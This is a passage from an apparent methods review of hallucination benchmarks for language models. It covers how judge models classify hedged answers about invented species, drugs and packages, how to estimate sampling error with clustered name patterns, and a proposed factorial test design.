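### How judges label cautious answers

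A judge model must decide how much doubt counts as an abstention, and its instructions can differ by category. Bang and colleagues use separate instructions for species and medicines. In a species example, a model answers that *Psychomyiella retortus* "appears to be" a caddisfly, and the response is labelled as belief. In a medicine example, a model answers that Dalevo-M Granules "seems to be a specific medication" but isn't widely recognised, and the response is labelled as disbelief. Both labels are defensible because the second response expresses more doubt, but many responses would fall between the two.

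HalluLens counts Claude's hedged description of the invented plant *Koponeniella brandegeei* as a fabrication. In PHANTOMBENCH, a response passes if it contains "sufficient uncertainty", and the judge decides how much is sufficient.

The scoring rules also conflict over guesses about what a name means. Jung and Gonen treat guessing a possible meaning from the parts of a name as a form of abstention. Mo and colleagues tell their judge that discussing the name in a medical context counts as treating the drug as real. A response that says "dimicillin" sounds like a penicillin but can't be confirmed could therefore pass the first test and fail the second.

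In the software study by Dasu and colleagues, about 19% of the hallucinations were code with a warning attached. Counting those as abstentions would lower the overall hallucination rate from 54% to about 44%. The drop would be proportionally largest for the three models with the lowest rates, since 29% of their hallucinations carried a warning, compared with 4% for the two oldest models. However, the labels for hedging are less reliable than those for outcomes. The judge agreed with human labels on 94% of outcomes, but on only 67% when classifying hallucinations as confident, hedged or of some other kind.

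Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers. All but one thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work. The team also tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on real trivia questions in many wordings. The models gave confident wrong answers to every version of 36% of the questions they had first got wrong. That share fell to 4% when the researchers added a version inviting the model to say "I don't know", because in most of these cases the model then expressed uncertainty at least once.

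Models may hedge more about some kinds of things than others, which could distort comparisons between categories. If Claude hedges more about invented species than about invented bookstores, a strict rule would widen the gap between species and businesses, but neither benchmark reports hedging by category.

### How much of a gap could be chance?

A rate from a limited number of names also has sampling error. If the names are independent, the 95% margin is about

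1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where *p* is the measured rate and *n* the number of names. A rate of 20% on 100 names gives 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100), or about 8 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 28%.

Jung and Gonen tested larger models on a subset of PHANTOMBENCH that has 100 names for each entity category. With that sample size, two categories with rates near 20% would have to differ by about 11 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

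The real margins are probably wider, because names built from the same pattern aren't independent. If a model accepts one name that begins "Conference on", it may well accept the next. The program uses each pattern up to 20 times, so 100 names might come from as few as five patterns. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing *n* by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where *m* is the number of names per pattern and ρ measures how alike the outcomes within a pattern are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With m = 20 and an assumed ρ of 0.2, the divisor is 4.8. The 100 names then carry about as much information as 21 independent ones, and the margin grows from 8 points to 17. For the 300 invented natural disasters, it would grow from under 5 points to about 10. Nobody has published ρ for these names, so the figures are only an illustration.

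Testing more models doesn't remove the effect of the chosen names, because every model sees the same ones. Of the 12 requests for invented npm packages in the software study, ten fooled at least 16 of the 17 models. Dasu and colleagues allow for this by resampling requests instead of responses when they calculate their intervals. Bang and colleagues repeat the whole test three times and find little variation, good evidence that chance plays a small part in HalluLens. But every repetition uses the same naming method, so repeating the test can't reveal any bias from that method.

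### A test that would separate the explanations

A better test would cover every combination of category, naming method and attribute. For example, researchers could take five categories (medicines, bacteria, businesses, festivals and legal terms) and make names for each in three ways: by recombining real names, by asking several models, and by stringing together pronounceable nonsense. Making 400 names for each of the 15 groups would give 6,000 names, and asking about four attributes of each would give 24,000 probes per model, about a tenth of what each of the six main models answered in PHANTOMBENCH. At an invention rate of 20%, the margin of error for each group would be about 4 percentage points, provided that few names shared a pattern.

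The wording, the judge's instructions and the standard for checking existence would have to be the same for every category. Testing a matching set of real things would show whether a model was separating real things from nonexistent ones or was just cautious about everything. If models still invented more details about bacteria than about businesses with all three kinds of name, the naming method couldn't be the cause. If the gap appeared only with recombined names, subject matter alone wouldn't explain it.

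No published study appears to have done this. The existing ones each vary part of the design:

| Study | Category | Naming method | Attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bang and colleagues | Varies | Changes with the category | Left to the model |
| Jung and Gonen | Varies | Differs between terms and entities | Varies |
| Mo and colleagues | Medicines only | Varies | Drug class or treatment |
| Münch and colleagues | Bacteria only | Varies | Only how much the model says it knows |
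| SyntHal | Varies | Fixed for each kind of subject | Varies |

Newer tests have the same gap. *The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)* (2025) uses GPT-5.1 to invent historical claims, experts such as "Professor Eleanor Vance", and technical concepts such as "the Mercer-Higgins exception" in ethics. The paper acknowledges that nobody calibrated how difficult each type is to spot, and leaves that to future work. If a model accepted fake concepts more often than fake experts, it could be because the model is worse at recognising fake concepts or because GPT-5.1 is better at inventing convincing concepts than convincing experts.
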